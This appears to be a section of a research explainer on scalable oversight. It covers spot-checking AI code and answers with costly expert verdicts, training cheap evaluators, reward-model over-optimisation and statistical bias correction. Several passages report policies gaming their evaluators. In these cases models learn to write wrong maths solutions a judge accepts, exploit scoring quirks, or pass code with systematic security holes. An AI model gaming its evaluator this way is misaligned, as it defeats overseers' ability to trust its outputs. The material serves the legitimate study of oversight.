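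More time doesn't necessarily make reviewers less inclined to accept an AI's answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people without specialist knowledge evaluate answers from GPT-4. After researching the questions online, participants became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. In a separate study, showing participants arguments for both possible answers made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Reviewers can also trust AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians frequently dismissing correct AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions.

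### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose a different kind of expert review, the comprehension audit, for companies that use AI to automate AI research. Independent auditors examine whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. The auditors pick a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained, at random or because of warning signs. After studying the code and records, they question the team in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. Team members may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to produce answers.

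Each important part of the work must have at least one person who can explain it. The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause releases of any system that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap. Repeated failures bring wider restrictions.

The number of audits needed is calculated the same way as for the sampling of judgements above. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if a quarter of contributions would fail, and 90 if 5% would.

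The audit is meant to stop work that nobody understands. Passing it doesn't mean the work is correct, because a team can understand its own code thoroughly and still overlook a flaw. The verdict also judges people's understanding, so it would be a poor training signal for a cheap evaluator. The proposal is untested, and its grading criteria will need refining in use. Scalable oversight protocols in general have no documented production use at frontier labs either, so the error rates above come from experiments and could be higher or lower in daily use.

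### Waiting for the result

Long verification judges an answer by evidence of how it turned out rather than by opinion. If an AI reports an experimental finding, another team can repeat the experiment. If it writes a code change, the company can run the software under heavy load for a month, or release it and record any outages. Such checks may need little attention from specialists, but they tie up equipment and take time. Checking an answer by its results in actual use is suitable only when the stakes are low, because any harm happens before the check is complete.

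Repeating an experiment can be slow. Schlicker and colleagues recruited their 48 participants between October 2023 and May 2024, and the results appeared in November 2026. Replications can also be wrong, because researchers commonly choose a sample large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a certain size, as this team did. One in five would miss such an effect. If an AI's finding fails to replicate, the finding may be false or the replication may have missed a real effect by chance.

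Field outcomes have a similar weakness, which gets worse the sooner the developer judges the result. Suppose a hidden fault in a code change has a 10% chance of causing an outage in any given month. About 27% of such faults will have caused an outage after three months and 47% after six, so even at six months more than half of the faulty changes would be judged sound. When an outage does happen, engineers have to work out which of thousands of changes caused it, and they may blame the wrong one.

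Waiting longer makes each verdict more accurate but more out of date. Suppose the company in the example retrains its fast policy every week and each check is a six-week test. The verdicts on changes written in week 1 arrive in week 7, after six rounds of retraining and about 140,000 further changes. If the week 1 policy often wrote code that leaked memory, the verdicts will reveal it, but by then the policy may no longer write such code. If the policy began making a new kind of mistake in week 5, the first verdicts on it will arrive in week 11, and the cheap evaluator may reward the mistake until then.

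Ordinary human labels can have the same problem. Elasky and colleagues note that developers typically collect them outside the training loop, which delays training and makes the labels increasingly "off-policy", meaning that they describe answers from a different version of the model than the one in training.

Old verdicts are still useful for teaching an evaluator to recognise faults such as memory leaks, in case the policy starts producing them again. But they are a poor guide to how often the current policy goes wrong, and a higher sampling rate would only produce more verdicts about the same old version. The company could pause retraining until the verdicts arrive, but it would lose six weeks' progress each time. It could also have specialists review changes immediately and use the later outcomes to measure how often the specialists were wrong, since their habits probably change more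 slowly than the policy does.

### Why more checks cannot fix a faulty check

Suppose that 10% of the company's code changes are bad, and that specialists miss 40% of the bad ones and wrongly fail 5% of the good ones. In 1,000 reviews, they will fail about 60 bad changes and 45 good ones. The resulting failure rate of 10.5% is close to the true 10%, but 43% of the failed changes are good, and 40 bad changes have passed. Reviewing all 100,000 changes would cost $10 million and give a more precise estimate of the same 10.5%. The specialists would still pass 4,000 bad changes and fail 4,500 good ones.

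Suppose the costly check rejects 60% of bad code changes and 5% of good ones. If its misses are random, a cheap evaluator trained on its verdicts can still learn to rank good code above bad, and more verdicts will help. But if the missed 40% all contain the same kind of security hole, more verdicts will only reinforce the evaluator's tendency to accept such code. Systematic errors in the check therefore limit how accurate spot-checking can be, however many answers are sampled.

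The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows such a ceiling in practice. The weaker AI judge scored every solution in training, a sampling rate of 100%. The model's accuracy on new problems still peaked at 72.6% and then fell, as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the researchers trained the model on the true answers instead, it reached 77.3%. Adding a critic to help the judge raised the peak to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap, and accuracy then held up for many more training steps.

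## Training a fast policy when most answers have no verdict

At a sampling rate of 1%, the company in the example ends each month with 1,000 code changes that have a specialist's verdict and 99,000 that don't. Training on both is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a problem Paul Christiano and his co-authors posed in 2016. A good method needs few rewards and not many more attempts than ordinary training.

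A developer can discard the unjudged answers, score them with a fast evaluator, or reward the ones that agree with the model's other answers. The developer can also skip scoring and train the policy to imitate the slow procedure's outputs.

### Using only the checked answers

The one advantage of throwing away the unjudged answers is that every reward comes from the oversight check, so the policy has no proxy evaluator to game. But the company would need more than eight years to collect the roughly 100,000 grades that Ye and Benton used for direct training.

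Many current training algorithms also need several verdicts on the same task. The policy answers one prompt several times, and the algorithm compares the rewards. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for its group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the policy writes eight answers per prompt and each has a 1% chance of being checked, only about one group in 370 will have at least two verdicts to compare. The company could instead review all eight answers to 125 randomly chosen tasks. That uses the same 1,000 reviews but covers a narrower range of work.

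### Rewarding answers that agree

A developer can also reward unchecked answers for matching the model's other answers to the same question. The model might attempt a mathematics problem eight times, and the developer treats the most common final answer as correct. This often works because a model's consistent answers tend to be right. When the most common answer is wrong, however, training makes the model give it more often with each round, until the model is confidently wrong.

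Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TraPO*, used a small set of problems with known answers to keep this process on course. Their method works as follows:

1. The model first trains only on the labelled problems. For each one, the developer records the pass rate, meaning the share of attempts that reach the known answer, and how it changes over training.
2. For each unlabelled problem, the developer records the share of attempts that match the most common answer.
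3. The developer compares the history of each unlabelled problem with the average history of the labelled ones.
4. Unlabelled problems with a closely matching history join the training, with the most common answer as the reward. The rest stay out.

The assumption is that if the model is really learning to solve an unlabelled problem, its performance on that problem will improve in the same pattern as on the labelled problems. The evidence supports this, since accuracy was more than 40% higher on the tenth of unlabelled problems that best matched the pattern than on the tenth that matched it worst.

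A model with seven billion parameters averaged 39.4% on six mathematics tests after training on 1,000 labelled problems alone. Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems, with agreement or confidence as their reward, brought the average to 40.0% at best, and adding the matching step brought it to 42.6%. Models trained on 45,000 problems without labels reached at most 38.3%, and in a test on another model, training without labels collapsed within tens of steps. A few labels therefore helped more than many unlabelled problems, but mainly when they were used to choose which unlabelled problems to trust.

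Training on 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems gave an average score of 45.6%, against 45.5% for training on 45,000 labelled ones. Yang and colleagues report slightly lower scores for their method on two tests, although they claim it won on every one. It scored 24.3% against 25.1% on the 2024 AIME and 60.0% against 62.0% on the AMC, both American school competitions.

These savings would be hard to reproduce in code review. Voting requires short final answers that a program can compare, but two good fixes for the same bug may have almost no lines in common. A specialist's verdict is also less useful than a label because it covers only one code change, while a known answer lets a program score every later attempt at the same problem. Finally, agreement does not protect against mistakes that the model makes consistently. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026)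 points to a similar failure in models that supply all their own rewards, and concludes that they still need human preferences from outside.

### Imitating the costly procedure

Training by imitation needs no scores. Suppose an expert, helped by several copies of the policy, can work out a good answer in an hour. The developer trains the policy to give the same answer immediately. The expert and copies of the improved policy then produce better answers, which the policy learns to imitate.

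*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification for tasks that no single person can do or judge. The expert breaks a question into smaller ones, copies of the model answer them, and the expert combines the results. At first the model's help is worthless and the expert can answer only easy questions. The model learns to answer those, which lets the expert and the copies together answer slightly harder ones, and so on. If everything goes well, the model eventually approximates the work of an enormous team of copies of the expert.

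The expert takes part in only a sample of this work. A second model learns to predict the expert's decisions, such as which smaller question to ask next, and stands in for the expert when the team produces training examples. This model needs constant updating because the expert reacts to the policy's answers, which keep changing. A cheap evaluator goes out of date in the same way.

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Ordinary training required tens of millions of correct answers. Iterated amplification learned almost as fast from tens of thousands of examples of how to break a question down, though it used about twice as much computation per question. The "expert" was a short program, so the experiment showed that the training process can be stable, but not that people can break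 down real problems this way.

Imitation does not reward a policy for answers that a scoring model overrates, so training does not push the policy towards gaming the score. Distillation error still enters twice, because the model of the expert makes mistakes and the policy then imitates a team that includes that model. Imitation also requires the expensive procedure to produce answers. If a specialist only reviews code, the company would have to pay for rewritten changes as well. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications, the policy would instead be trained to maximise a reward function learned from the expert's team, which would bring back the scoring model.

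*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a design that combines imitation with checks. A human with access to the model also inspects it each time training changes it.

### The Atari and robotics experiments

Cheap evaluators have been used far more than the alternatives. An early demonstration was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which taught AI systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the one they preferred. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the policy was trained on its predictions. People judged less than 1% of what the systems did.

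The network gives each clip a reward r, and the formula e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) estimates the chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%, and if clip 1's reward is one point higher, it is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards to fit people's choices. Many later evaluators use this formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, because people find it easier to compare two things consistently than to score each one.

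With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robotics tasks. With 5,500 comparisons per game, it equalled or beat ordinary training on some of the seven Atari games, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert with human feedback. It also learned tasks that had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

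The timing of the comparisons mattered as much as their number. When the researchers collected them all at the start of training, the network learned only part of the goal. In Pong, a table tennis game, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to very long rallies. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

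Each of those comparisons took three to five seconds, and the researchers put the price of 5,000 at about $36. At $100 per review, 5,500 verdicts would cost the company $550,000, so it has to get much more from each verdict.

### Over-optimisation

The Pong player shows what happens when a policy trains against an evaluator that is only partly right. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model define the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller evaluators, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then optimised a policy against each one. The true quality rose at first and then fell, while the small evaluator's score kept rising.

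They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the policy's answers have moved, statistically, from those it gave at the start. It is zero if nothing has changed. With d as its square root, the true quality R followed one of two curves:

- R = d(α − βd) when the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest, a method called best-of-n;
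- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α reflects how much the evaluator helps at first, and β how quickly its errors reduce that benefit as d grows. For best-of-n, true quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the best achievable gain. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, it would be best to pick from about 150 answers. Picking from 60,000 would give an answer that the evaluator scores higher, but with about a third less gain in true quality.

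Larger evaluators and more training data both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, evaluators of every size did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training but did not over-optimise more. Subtracting a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point, a common safeguard, had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early.

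Ordinary random errors in the evaluator are not enough to explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the evaluator's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better than average. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. For true quality to fall, the evaluator must make worse errors, such as rare but enormous overestimates or a consistent preference for some feature that the policy can exaggerate.

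Overoptimization can also occur without a separate evaluator. Some methods train the policy directly on people's preferences, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

The number of verdicts also limits how much optimisation an evaluator can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed a simplified model in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with spread σ. The gain in true quality is at most about σ√(2 min(K, log M)), where K is the KL divergence the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons behind the evaluator. (The full formula also scales M by the share of answers relevant to a given prompt.) Training until K exceeds log M doesn't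 raise this ceiling and risks over-optimisation. The formula closely fitted their experiments with real language models, which used up to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a model with 70 billion parameters. Since log M grows very slowly, a developer with few verdicts should stop early or collect fresh ones during training.

### Refreshing the evaluator

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how well fresh verdicts keep an evaluator accurate over four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each round they collected preferences on new answers to 1,000 instructions, then retrained the evaluator and then the policy. A larger reward model again gave the preferences in place of people.

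In the first round, a policy trained for too long ended up with a negative true score. In the fourth, the score stayed positive even after heavy optimisation. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, though, and every version tested still showed some over-optimisation.

Evaluators did much better when they trained on the preferences from all rounds, not just the latest, and the policy did much better when each round restarted it from the original model. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it over-optimised again in the second round, and even with a better evaluator its average true score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. The company should therefore keep its old verdicts and a copy of every earlier policy.

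Short training runs may not need a refreshed evaluator. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) used an evaluator with about 26 billion parameters to train a much smaller model to solve mathematics problems. The researchers, who work for the company that built the evaluator, adjusted its confidence using 1,024 labelled answers and then left it unchanged. After 100 steps, the small model's accuracy on a standard test had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% reached by training with the answer key. But the evaluator was overconfident on problems that the small model usually failed, giving answers an average 28% chance of being right when only 17% were. The run was also too short to show whether the evaluator would have stayed reliable in a longer one.

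### Ye and Benton's experiments

Ye and Benton designed their loop for scarce, detailed verdicts. In one setting, Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each answer, then scored the answer out of 100. The cheap evaluator was a copy of the model used as the policy, so it was much weaker than the expert.

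Training directly on the expert's scores raised the average by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. Ye and Benton call this increase the performance gap and report how much of it each cheaper method recovered. For stories, recovering 35% of the gap means improving the average by about 14 points.

The baseline gave the weak model the expert's grading instructions and trained against its scores. The expert graded occasional samples so the researchers could stop training once quality began to fall. This method recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for research plans, so Haiku 4.5 was already a fairly useful judge of its own kind of work. Over-optimisation set in quickly in both settings.

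The full method follows the usual loop, in which training pauses while the expert critiques a random sample of the policy's current answers and the researchers update the evaluator, and then the same policy trains further. The researchers tried two ways of updating the evaluator. One was prompting, which changes the evaluator's instructions but not its parameters. A strong model compared the expert's grades with the evaluator's on ten answers and wrote a rubric, a detailed marking guide. The researchers generated 10 or 20 rubrics this way and combined the three that best matched the expert's grades. After every 50 training steps, the expert graded 100 answers, and the researchers gave the evaluator a new rubric if quality had dropped significantly.

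The other was fine-tuning, in which the evaluator trained on the expert's critiques and scores until it could produce similar ones. With this approach, the updates came at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model as evaluator, no updates | 8% of the gap | 39% of the gap |
| Prompting with rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
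| Fine-tuning, fewest samples | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, most samples | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Prompting clearly worked only for stories. For research plans it did no better than the baseline, and in both settings the first rubric brought nearly all of the benefit. Most of the expert's samples were used to detect over-optimisation and choose between rubrics. Showing the evaluator a few of the expert's critiques as examples mostly did not help, although using separate examples for each story topic also recovered about 35%.

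Fine-tuning worked much better but needed a large first batch. Fine-tuning on a small number of critiques made the story evaluator agree with the expert less than before, and it improved only with thousands. The cheapest run for stories began with 3,000 expert samples and added 1,500 every 500 steps. At 1,000 reviews a month, the company would need three months of reviews before training could start and six weeks of reviews for each update.

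Like Wolf and colleagues, Ye and Benton found that a policy is hard to correct once it has over-optimised. In a further test on stories, they started again from the original policy and trained it with evaluators from different stages of the process. The first evaluator, which had been trained only on the original policy's stories, could not recover the whole gap, but those from the second and third rounds could. These later evaluators had evidently learned about faults that the original policy rarely produced from critiques of more optimised stories.

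The study covers only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and results varied noticeably between runs that differed only in random seed. Claude Opus, rather than a human, played the expert and also supplied the final measure of quality. Its scores for the same story typically varied by four or five points. If the policy learned to write in ways that Claude Opus scored highly but a human reader would dislike, that would still count as progress in the results. The experiments show how well a cheap evaluator can replace a more expensive one, but not whether the answers were good. They also used the expert's verdicts only to update the evaluator, without a correction term for the evaluator's remaining bias.

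### Why written judgements lasted longer

For the story task, Ye and Benton also trained an evaluator on the expert's scores alone. It received as many verdicts as the largest fine-tuning run, but over-optimisation began within 200 steps of every update. Each update restored the evaluator's agreement with the expert on the policy's current stories, but this agreement quickly disappeared. Evaluators trained on the full critiques stayed useful for many hundreds of steps.

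A likely reason is that a score doesn't include an explanation. Suppose the expert gives several stories 35 out of 100 because their endings are clichés, and most of these stories happen to be set at sea. An evaluator that sees only the scores may learn to give low scores to stories set at sea. The policy can then score well by writing clichéd endings for stories set elsewhere. A critique that names the cliché gives the evaluator a reason that also applies to stories unlike any in the sample. Consistent with this, evaluators that learned from critiques alone did as well as those that saw both critiques and scores. This could help human specialists, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with an answer than to score answers consistently.

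However, one kind of evaluator wrote out an assessment before giving a score, while the other produced a number directly, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of the critiques. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports a similar comparison, with the same weakness, in training a model for empathetic conversation. Training was stable with an evaluator that wrote its judgements, while one that only produced scores led to severe gaming.

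Other evidence suggests that having judges write out their reasoning doesn't help by itself. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) also studied story writing. It compared judges that reasoned in writing before choosing the better of two stories with judges that chose directly. On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger reference model. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the direct judges produced better policies, according to the same reference model.

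These reasoning judges had no expert critiques to learn from. Training rewarded any reasoning that led to the right choice, and with only two options, poor reasoning often leads to it by luck. *EnGRICH* (2026) addresses the same weakness by learning grading criteria from a small number of human critiques, then using them to assess reasoning where people gave only a preference. Ye and Benton's written judgements therefore probably helped because of what the expert wrote, rather than because the evaluator had to write something. This conclusion is tentative because Raychev and colleagues also used different training methods for their two kinds of judge, and a follow-up with another reference model was inconclusive.

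### Choosing which answers to send to the expert

Ye and Benton tested whether an expert's time is better spent on answers the evaluator is unsure about than on random ones. In their prompting experiments, the evaluator's instructions had room for only a few examples, which they selected from a pool of about 100 answers. They picked either the answers on which the evaluator's own repeated grades varied most or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method produced an evaluator that agreed better with the expert than random selection did. Chance differences between prompts produced from the same examples mattered more than how they chose the examples.

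Similarly, in the earlier work on Atari games and robots, Christiano and colleagues usually asked people about the clips on which several copies of their evaluator disagreed, and on some tasks this did worse than picking clips at random. Neither result rules out a better selection method, and Ye and Benton didn't test one with fine-tuning, which can use thousands of examples. But a company that samples at random, as the M/p bound requires, has no strong evidence that it is losing much.

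### Advantage correlation as a warning sign

A developer wants to detect a failing evaluator before the policy gets worse. Ye and Benton used a measure called advantage correlation. For each prompt, they calculated how closely the evaluator's advantages followed the expert's across a group of answers, on a scale from −1 to 1, and then averaged the results over all prompts.

Suppose the expert gives four stories on the same topic 40, 50, 60 and 70 points, and the evaluator gives them 70, 75, 80 and 85. The evaluator's scores are far too high, but their correlation with the expert's is a perfect 1. The high scores do no harm, because training depends only on how an answer compares with others in its group. If the evaluator had reversed the order, the correlation would be −1, and training would favour the worst story.

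There is a mathematical reason to expect the measure to work. A small training step makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to the advantage the evaluator gives it. This changes the expert's average score roughly in proportion to the average product of the evaluator's advantage and the expert's score. If the two tend to rise together, that average is positive and the step should raise the expert's average score.

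In the experiments, the correlation fell during training, and it fell faster for evaluators that were easier to over-optimise. It also helped in choosing between rubrics, since those that agreed better with the expert at the start usually led to greater improvement. But measuring it cleanly took about 1,000 expert samples, the company's entire monthly supply.

A positive correlation is also weak reassurance, because in some later rounds it stayed positive while the expert's score fell. Estimates based on the same reasoning about small steps nearly always predicted improvement, even when quality was getting worse. Ye and Benton suggest that this is because quality tends to rise gradually but can collapse suddenly, for example when the policy starts to ramble or becomes incoherent. An average over ordinary answers gives little information about a collapse that has just begun.

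The measure also doesn't allow a fair comparison between different kinds of evaluator. Some prompts that contained examples of the expert's grading agreed well with the expert at the start, but over-optimisation came sooner with them than with rubrics. Raychev and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale with the judges they trained. Some half-trained reasoning judges produced better policies than fully trained ones that were more accurate on fixed examples. In one comparison, a policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo points and fell to 501 by the end, while a policy trained with a less accurate judge that chose without reasoning peaked at 961.

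The most direct warning sign is a fall in the expert's own scores for the policy's latest answers. Ye and Benton checked for such a fall using 100 expert samples at a time. The company could run ten of these tests a month, but that would leave no other reviews for improving the evaluator.

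## Using checked answers to correct the cheap evaluator's bias

The developer can use the verdicts to retrain the cheap evaluator, and also to measure the average error in its scores and subtract it.

Suppose the company wants to know what share of this month's 100,000 code changes is safe to merge. The evaluator passes 90% of them, but specialists would pass only 80%. Pooling the specialists' 1,000 verdicts with the evaluator's scores for the other 99,000 changes and taking the average gives 0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 90%, or 89.9%. This removes only a hundredth of the bias, because verdicts make up a hundredth of the data. In general, if specialists check a share p of the changes, a share 1 − p of the bias remains.

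Pooling human and AI labels causes the same problem in training. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that adding a few human labels to a large set of AI labels does not generally correct the AI's biases and may reinforce them.

### The correction term

Let G be the cheap evaluator's score for an answer and H the verdict the costly check would give it. Let ξ (the Greek letter xi) be 1 if the answer gets the costly check and 0 otherwise. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, give each answer the value

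G + (H − G) × ξ / p

and average these values over all the answers. An unchecked answer keeps its cheap score. A checked answer also gets a correction term, the verdict minus the cheap score, divided by p. At p = 1%, this multiplies the gap by 100, since each checked answer has to represent 100 answers.

The average is right however biased the evaluator is. The proof takes two lines:

1. The draw ignores the answer, so ξ is independent of H and G and has mean p. The correction term therefore has mean E(H − G) × p/p = E(H) − E(G).
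2. Adding the mean of the cheap scores gives E(G) + E(H) − E(G) = E(H).

In the example, the verdicts on checked changes would average about 10 percentage points lower than the evaluator's scores for them. Subtracting this gap from 90% gives about 80%, the figure the company wanted to know. The proof requires that every answer has some chance of being checked and, as before, that the evaluator scores each checked answer before it trains on the verdict.

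Being right on average doesn't make any single estimate accurate. For T answers with independent draws, the expected squared error of the estimate is

(1/T) × [Var(H) + M × (1/p − 1)],

where Var(H) is the variance of the verdicts and M is the average of (H − G)². The second term grows as p falls. Suppose specialists score changes out of ten, with a variance of 4, and M is 2. At p = 1%, the estimate for 100,000 changes will typically be off by about 0.045 points. At p = 0.1%, it will be off by about 0.14. Ignoring the evaluator and averaging the 1,000 verdicts would give a typical error of 0.063 at p = 1%, so the cheap scores do help. The best value of p depends on the two prices as well as on M.

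### Ten answers by hand

Here are ten code changes with their cheap scores and the verdicts that specialists would give if they reviewed them all.

| Change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap score G | 9 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 6.3 |
| Verdict H | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 5.3 |
| H − G | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |

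The company can afford two reviews and picks two of the ten changes at random, so p is 0.2 for each. If it picks changes 1 and 4, the corrections are −1/0.2 = −5 and 0. The cheap scores add up to 63, so the corrected total is 58 and the estimate is 5.8. If it picks changes 2 and 6, the corrections are −5 and −20, and the estimate is 3.8.

Of the 45 possible pairs of changes, 15 give the true figure of 5.3, 18 give 5.8 and 3 give 6.3. The 9 pairs that include change 6 give 3.8 or 4.3. The average over all 45 is 5.3, while pooling would average 6.1. A typical corrected estimate is off by about 0.7 points. Averaging the two verdicts alone is also unbiased, but is typically off by about 1.5 points because it depends heavily on whether the changes drawn are good or bad.

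Only the average of the corrected values is meaningful, so a single answer's corrected value should not be read as a better score for that answer. For example, when the draw picks change 6, its corrected value is 9 − 20 = −11 on a scale that ends at ten. However, if training used these values as rewards, a penalty of that size would also affect how rewarding gaming is.

Most of the variation in the estimates comes from change 6, the one the evaluator misjudged badly. If the evaluator had overrated every change by exactly one point, every pair would have given 5.3. With a fixed number of checks, a constant bias therefore adds no uncertainty, which comes only from how much the evaluator's errors vary between changes.

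### Roots in survey sampling

Statisticians have used this correction since the 1970s. A survey office may have a rough prediction for everyone in a population, perhaps from old records, and accurate answers from a small sample. It averages the predictions and adds the sample's average error, measured as the accurate answer minus the prediction. In machine learning, the method became popular as prediction-powered inference, which combines many model predictions with a few trusted labels. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the prediction-powered formula for an average is identical to the "difference estimator" that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the paper that introduced the newer name, acknowledged the connection.

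Researchers are again applying the method to surveys, now with language models as the predictors. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) uses the same two-line argument to combine AI predictions of people's answers with a smaller number of real responses.

A common refinement multiplies the evaluator's scores by a factor λ, usually between 0 and 1, wherever they appear in the formula. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. Setting λ = 1 gives the estimator above, and setting λ = 0 uses only the verdicts. The best λ depends on how well the scores track the verdicts. Adjusting λ protects the developer from a poor evaluator, which at λ = 1 could make the estimate less precise than one based on the verdicts alone.

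With the best λ, the cheap scores make each verdict worth about 1/(1 − ρ² × (1 − p)) verdicts, where ρ is the correlation between scores and verdicts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which in its simulations made a sample worth about 1.5 times its size. Some evaluators fall far short of that. In head-to-head comparisons of chatbots, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.18 between GPT-5.2's choices and people's. That is a ρ² of about 0.03, which makes 1,000 verdicts worth about 1,030.

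Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested the method on product search by estimating the share of the top four results that were relevant to the shopper's query. With 30 human-labelled queries alone, the standard error, or typical sampling error, was 4.45. Adding an AI judge's labels for 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, about the same as using 48 human-labelled queries alone. Adding only 3,000 AI-labelled queries worked nearly as well, because most of the remaining uncertainty came from the 30 human-labelled ones. In a live search system, the corrected estimates ranked three versions in an order that a test on customers later confirmed. The AI judge's raw scores couldn't separate the versions, because it overrated all of them.

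A correction that is right for the overall average may be wrong for groups within it. Suppose the evaluator scores Python code two points too high and Java code correctly. If half the changes are in each language, the overall correction is −1. Applying it to both leaves Python scores one point too high and Java scores one point too low. Mozer shows that more verdicts do not reduce this kind of error. The company would need a separate correction for each language, each based on fewer verdicts.

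### Correcting the loss during training

The correction can also go into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Xia and colleagues do this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on preferences. For each pair of answers, a label marks one as better. Let the margin m measure how much training has raised the policy's preference for the labelled winner over the loser. The loss for the pair is log(1 + e^−m), which is 0.69 when m is 0, 0.31 when m is 1, and 1.31 when m is −1. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the labelled winner, even when the label is wrong.

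Their debiased version, DB-DPO, works as follows:

1. An AI judge labels a large number of pairs, and the developer computes the average loss on those labels.
2. The same judge also labels the smaller set of pairs that have human labels.
3. On this smaller set, the developer computes the average loss twice, once with the AI's labels and once with the human ones.
4. The developer subtracts the AI-versus-human difference from the average loss in step 1 and trains the policy on the result.

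If the two sets of pairs are alike, the AI labels' contribution cancels on average, leaving the loss that human labels would have given. This is the same correction term, applied to losses instead of scores.

Pairs on which the human and the AI agree contribute nothing to the difference. If they disagree and the policy favours the AI's choice by a margin of 1, the loss is 0.31 with the AI's label and 1.31 with the human's. The difference is −1, so subtracting it adds 1 to the total. Training can lower that penalty by moving the policy away from the AI's choice. If there are 100 AI-labelled pairs for each human-labelled one, the penalty has 100 times the weight of a single AI-labelled pair, whereas pooling would give every pair the same weight.

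Xia and colleagues tested the method on summarising text. Their AI judge was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model they had adjusted to favour longer summaries. It agreed with the trusted labels only 63% of the time. They varied the share of prompts with trusted labels from 5% to 30% of a fixed pool of 14,764, then measured how often the trained policy's summaries beat reference summaries on 5,888 new prompts.

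A language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, supplied the "human" labels in this experiment. It also judged the results in the first two columns of figures below. The last two columns give the verdicts of GPT-6 Luna, which was not used in the training.

| Share of trusted labels | Pooled (Haiku) | DB-DPO (Haiku) | Pooled (GPT) | DB-DPO (GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 69.9% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
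| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 71.9% | 74.1% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 74.8% |

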